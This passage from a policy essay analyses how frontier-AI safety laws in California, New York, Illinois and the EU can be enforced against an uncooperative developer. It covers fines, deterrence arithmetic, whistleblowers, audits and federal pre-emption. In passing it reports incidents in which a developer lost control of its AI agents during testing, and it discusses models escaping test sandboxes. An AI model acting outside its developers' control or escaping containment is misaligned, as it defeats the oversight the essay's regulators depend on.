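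One objection is that only elected legislators can legitimately decide whom a law covers. California's legislators seem to have taken this view when they dropped the Attorney General's power to change SB 53's definitions. The EU addresses the objection by fixing the purpose in the Act and letting elected politicians veto the details. That seems adequate for changing a compute threshold, which legislators chose only as a rough sign of capability, but it would be less adequate for adding new kinds of duty or raising penalties.

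Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a risk no matter who has the power to amend the rules. A small office that hears from the same five developers every month may come to share their view of what is practical. But keeping decisions with elected politicians does not protect against lobbying either. California's Legislature raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold to meet opponents' concerns. BIS's record also suggests that officials who can tighten a rule overnight can suspend it just as quickly, for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

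Lawmakers could partly address this by making definitions quicker to tighten than to loosen. A state office could extend a definition to cover a newly discovered gap after 30 days' notice, but the change would lapse after 18 months unless the legislature confirmed it. Loosening a definition would require published reasons and a full comment period. The office would sometimes cover a harmless model by mistake, and Alder would bear some of the burden until the change lapsed or the office corrected it. Legislators would also have more evidence than usual when they voted, because they could see how Birch had responded to the temporary change.

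## Enforcement against a developer that does not cooperate

Quick amendments help only if officials know what Birch is doing, and under the state laws they know mostly what Birch has told them. California's investigation of OpenAI suggests that even a subpoena may not get them much more information. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The Attorney General says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

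OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office. The figure of 80 also comes from the company and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

Even a candid developer can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

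### Ways of finding out

| Means | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for staff who work on the gravest risks | General labour law only | Special protection, with an anonymous channel | General EU rules on whistleblowers |
| Demands for documents | Attorney General's general powers | The same; the new office can also add reporting duties | Attorney General's general powers | Commission, with fines for refusing |
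| Testing the model | No state power | No state power | No state power | Commission can evaluate models |
| Reports from cloud providers | No | No | No | No |

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 are stronger than the rest of the law. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the Attorney General can sue over the developer's other duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Once an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did (Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

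But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on Birch's training team who notices that the company has miscounted its compute may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Birch could also reduce the number of protected employees by keeping its risk team small. Legislators could avoid this by protecting anyone who works for a developer, including contractors.

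Lawmakers could also pay whistleblowers for information, but this works only if the fines are large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

How well a document demand works depends on what happens when a company refuses. If Birch sends a state Attorney General a few blog posts, the office has to ask a court to order a fuller answer, which takes time. The European Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a demand or giving a misleading answer as for breaking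 the underlying duty, so Birch would gain little by doing either.

The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may not be able to use them early enough. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase but will do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but couldn't check the sandbox beforehand. However, its own guidelines on managing risk during training suggest that the rules apply earlier.

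On 18 September, California's Governor Newsom signed an order that brought forward some deadlines in the state's new auditor laws by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. For now, no official has a right to walk in and inspect Birch's logs.

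Cloud companies could provide an independent check on training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep records for the Attorney General. If Birch claimed to have used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, officials could compare that with its cloud bills. That check wouldn't work if Birch owned its chips, so the duty would also have to cover developers' own data centres. The state could keep the reports confidential, since cloud customers might object to revealing their plans.

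### Penalties and the chance of paying them

Suppose Birch now has $20 billion in annual revenue and saves $40 million by complying only with the letter of the law. Leaving aside any loss of customers, staff and trust, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the chance of punishment, p, is greater than S / F, where S is the saving and F is the penalty. The table uses the maximum penalty for a single violation. New York's figures come from Pozza and colleagues, Illinois' from National Law Review, and the EU's from cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

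| Law | Maximum for one violation | Most that Birch could pay | Chance of punishment that cancels the $40 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 6.7% |

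A single $1 million fine cannot deter Birch, which would still be $39 million ahead even if punishment were certain. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If Birch had a 10% chance of being punished for everything it did, California would need to prove more than 400 violations, and New York or Illinois more than 134, before the expected penalties exceeded Birch's $40 million saving.

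The EU's percentage fine scales with a company's size, but the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports. Google's parent company takes in more than $400 billion a year, so the fines were roughly a quarter of 1% of its revenue. The same share of Birch's revenue would be $50 million, and letter-only compliance would pay off for Birch unless the chance of punishment reached 80%.

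Fines also deter less when the possible harm exceeds what a company could ever pay. Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite, as quoted in a complaint by four campaign groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). If a fine or lawsuit after such an incident would bankrupt Birch anyway, making it ten times larger wouldn't make Birch more careful. So officials have to punish a missed test or a hidden report before a catastrophe happens.

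### Counting violations

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose Birch releases five models in a year and breaks all twelve commitments in its framework each time. A court might count one continuing violation, five violations (one per release) or 60 (one per broken commitment). Birch would then owe at most $1 million, $5 million or $60 million, and only the $60 million is more than it saved.

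California's suit against OpenAI has the same problem, with much smaller penalties per violation. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the state's Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and California courts can count misleading statements one by one. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The Unfair Competition Law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations.

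A daily penalty would make the total easier to predict. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a draft bill with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A year-long violation could cost Birch $365 million, so an 11% chance of paying it would cancel the saving. Daily fines suit a missing audit or report, which a developer can supply at any time. They work less well for a test that Birch should have run before a release, unless the law defines when the violation ends.

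### Orders, market bans and signatures

An injunction orders the developer to comply, and ignoring one is contempt of court. If a judge ordered Birch to finish its tests before selling a model, Birch would have to pay for the testing and could not release the model early. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason California sued OpenAI under laws that also allow injunctions. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would directly target any money saved by not complying.

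The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. If Birch had $4 billion in annual European revenue, each day off the market would cost it about $11 million, so the loss would exceed the $40 million saving after four days. But officials may hesitate to order a withdrawal because it would also disrupt the hospitals and banks that use the model. A partial restriction, such as stopping new sales or switching off the model's hacking abilities, would be easier to use.

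Illinois also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the agency's fine for ignoring it is only $1,000 a day.

Personal certification would put some of the risk on an individual. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but no current frontier law requires anything similar. An executive who had to sign Birch's risk report would probably ask how many attempts the model got in the hacking test. That executive might also want the company's framework to promise as little as possible, so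 certification should cover facts and test results, not just compliance with the company's own promises.

### Starting gently and escalating

All these remedies would be burdensome if officials applied them to every developer. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan warned in *Going by the Book* (1982) that rules written for the worst companies needlessly burden the rest. When inspectors enforce every detail regardless of the danger, managers who had been willing to cooperate tend to contest the inspectors' findings, do the minimum and stop sharing information. If California reacted to Birch by requiring official approval for every monthly update, Alder would have to wait for permission each month, and it might stop telling officials about near misses that it didn't have to report.

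Bardach and Kagan studied industries such as manufacturing and health care, which have thousands of companies and routine inspections. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and almost no inspections, so California is far from having the problem they described. But their warning about lost information matters more in AI than in most industries, because officials depend heavily on what companies volunteer.

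In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators use both trust and punishment rather than choose between them. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company reforms, the regulator returns to a gentler approach. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, where companies cooperate partly because they know the regulator can escalate.

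The EU has most of this pyramid. The Commission can talk to a provider informally, demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes, impose a fine and remove the model from the market. It has already used the lower levels in roughly this way. Mondaq reports that in late August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal compliance talks. Companies that had joined the talks didn't receive these requests.

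California's frontier law offers few options between a letter and a lawsuit, and it caps fines at $1 million. It also has no office that deals with each developer regularly enough to tell whether it has improved. A regulator can't wait for a second offence before escalating if the first might kill thousands of people, so it should be able to skip steps when the danger is grave, even if the developer has behaved well until then.

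### A law with two levels

Legislators could write a law that increases a developer's duties after misconduct. Every large developer would start with light duties, such as writing a framework with specific commitments, reporting incidents, and having an auditor repeat a few of its tests each year. If a court or independent panel found that a developer had concealed an incident, falsified a result, or refused a lawful demand for information, then for the next two years the developer would have to give officials access to its models, accept an auditor chosen by the state, and notify the state before each release.

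A finding of concealment would also shift the burden of proof. Normally the state would have to prove that a model exceeded the compute threshold or that an update materially increased risk. After the finding, the law would presume both until the developer proved otherwise. Birch has the chip records and test logs, so it could easily rebut a presumption that was false. Without them, the state might never be able to prove its case, even if it was right. SB 53 already shifts the burden this way in whistleblower cases.

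If two years of heavier duties cost Birch $100 million, mostly through delays, a 40% chance of discovery would cancel its $40 million saving even without a fine. Alder would pay nothing extra. A developer that reported its own violation within, say, 30 days could pay a reduced fine and keep the light duties, which would give Birch a reason to come forward before anyone found out.

Alder might fail to report an incident because one engineer misread a log, and two years of close supervision would be an excessive response. Limiting the trigger for supervision to concealment that senior managers knew about, or recklessly avoided knowing about, would protect Alder. But it would also encourage Birch's managers not to ask questions, so the law should require developers to keep complete logs and treat missing logs as evidence against a developer unless it can explain the gap.

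### The record to December 2026

So far, officials have mostly investigated frontier developers under general consumer law. California's suit against OpenAI is the most advanced case about frontier safety. OpenAI has also faced an accusation under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Neither this claim nor the watchdog's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to a public finding.

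The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent formal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it, so this inquiry might change OpenAI's and Anthropic's duties before it leads to any fines.

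On the same day, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Those cases mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, so they may do little to clarify a developer's duties over catastrophic risk. The four campaign groups that quoted Anthropic's warning about insurance want an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They can't sue under SB 53, and to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property. Their case could fail on that point before a judge considers how the companies test their models.

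The European Commission's August requests came in two sets. One covered copyright and training data, and the other asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. More than 30 companies replied. Arab48 described their replies as being about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to the copyright and training data requests. On 6 November, the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, and which of them in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She called information requests the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible.

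By early December 2026, no court had ruled in any of these cases, and no authority had announced a fine under any of the four frontier laws. New York and Illinois can't begin enforcing theirs until January. A developer therefore has almost no evidence from which to estimate p, and the least cooperative one can reasonably assume p is low.

### Developers beyond reach

Ginkgo, the overseas developer with $2 billion in revenue, could face an EU fine of up to $60 million. But if it keeps all its money and staff at home, the Commission may be unable to collect, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. If Ginkgo's EU representative also resigns, the Commission can do little except bar Ginkgo from the EU market.

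That power matters to a company that wants European customers. Arab48 reports that some of the Commission's August requests went to Chinese companies. If any of those companies refuses to answer, the Commission will have to decide whether to keep a popular foreign model out of Europe.

Closing the market to Ginkgo doesn't stop people from using weights it has already published, because nobody can recall the copies. Lawmakers could instead place duties on companies within their jurisdiction. For example, the law could allow a cloud company to offer Ginkgo's model to local customers only if Ginkgo had filed its safety framework and test results. This would affect Ginkgo's business customers but not a criminal who had downloaded the weights. It would also reduce Alder's disadvantage from bearing costs at home that Ginkgo, its foreign rival, avoids.

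### The threat from Washington

Developers might also escape the state laws if federal law overrides them (pre-emption). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving general laws on fraud and consumer protection alone (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state AI laws are already pre-empted.

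None of these steps is a statute, and no court has accepted the argument behind them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. A state can therefore weaken its law during a lawsuit without a court ruling, though Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to change theirs.

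Congress could pre-empt state laws much more clearly, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of all three state laws. The bill would leave generally applicable law in place, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could probably go ahead even if the state could no longer strengthen SB 53.

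Pre-emption wouldn't necessarily help Birch. Besides the daily fines, the June draft would have required an audit every six months and given auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, which is more than any state requires. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is weaker for frontier law because the three states share most of their definitions and place few duties on small companies. At the same event, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that AI changes too quickly for a three-year freeze.

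In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout gives another reason to keep state enforcement, which is that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act if companies capture a federal regulator. California's suit fits her argument, since it went ahead while the White House was relying on a voluntary accord. The drawback is that a developer may have to answer several overlapping investigations, as OpenAI does now.

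The November elections have made broad pre-emption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will also have only 56 Senate seats, when most bills need 60 votes, and the president could veto the bill.

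Under a federal minimum of this kind, Birch could dispute which state laws count as weaker. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California kept its 15-day deadline but extended its law to escapes that hurt nobody. Birch could argue that the longer deadline made California's whole law weaker, so the wider definition had lapsed too. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the laws be compared one duty at a time, and that each state duty stay in force until a court decides it is weaker.
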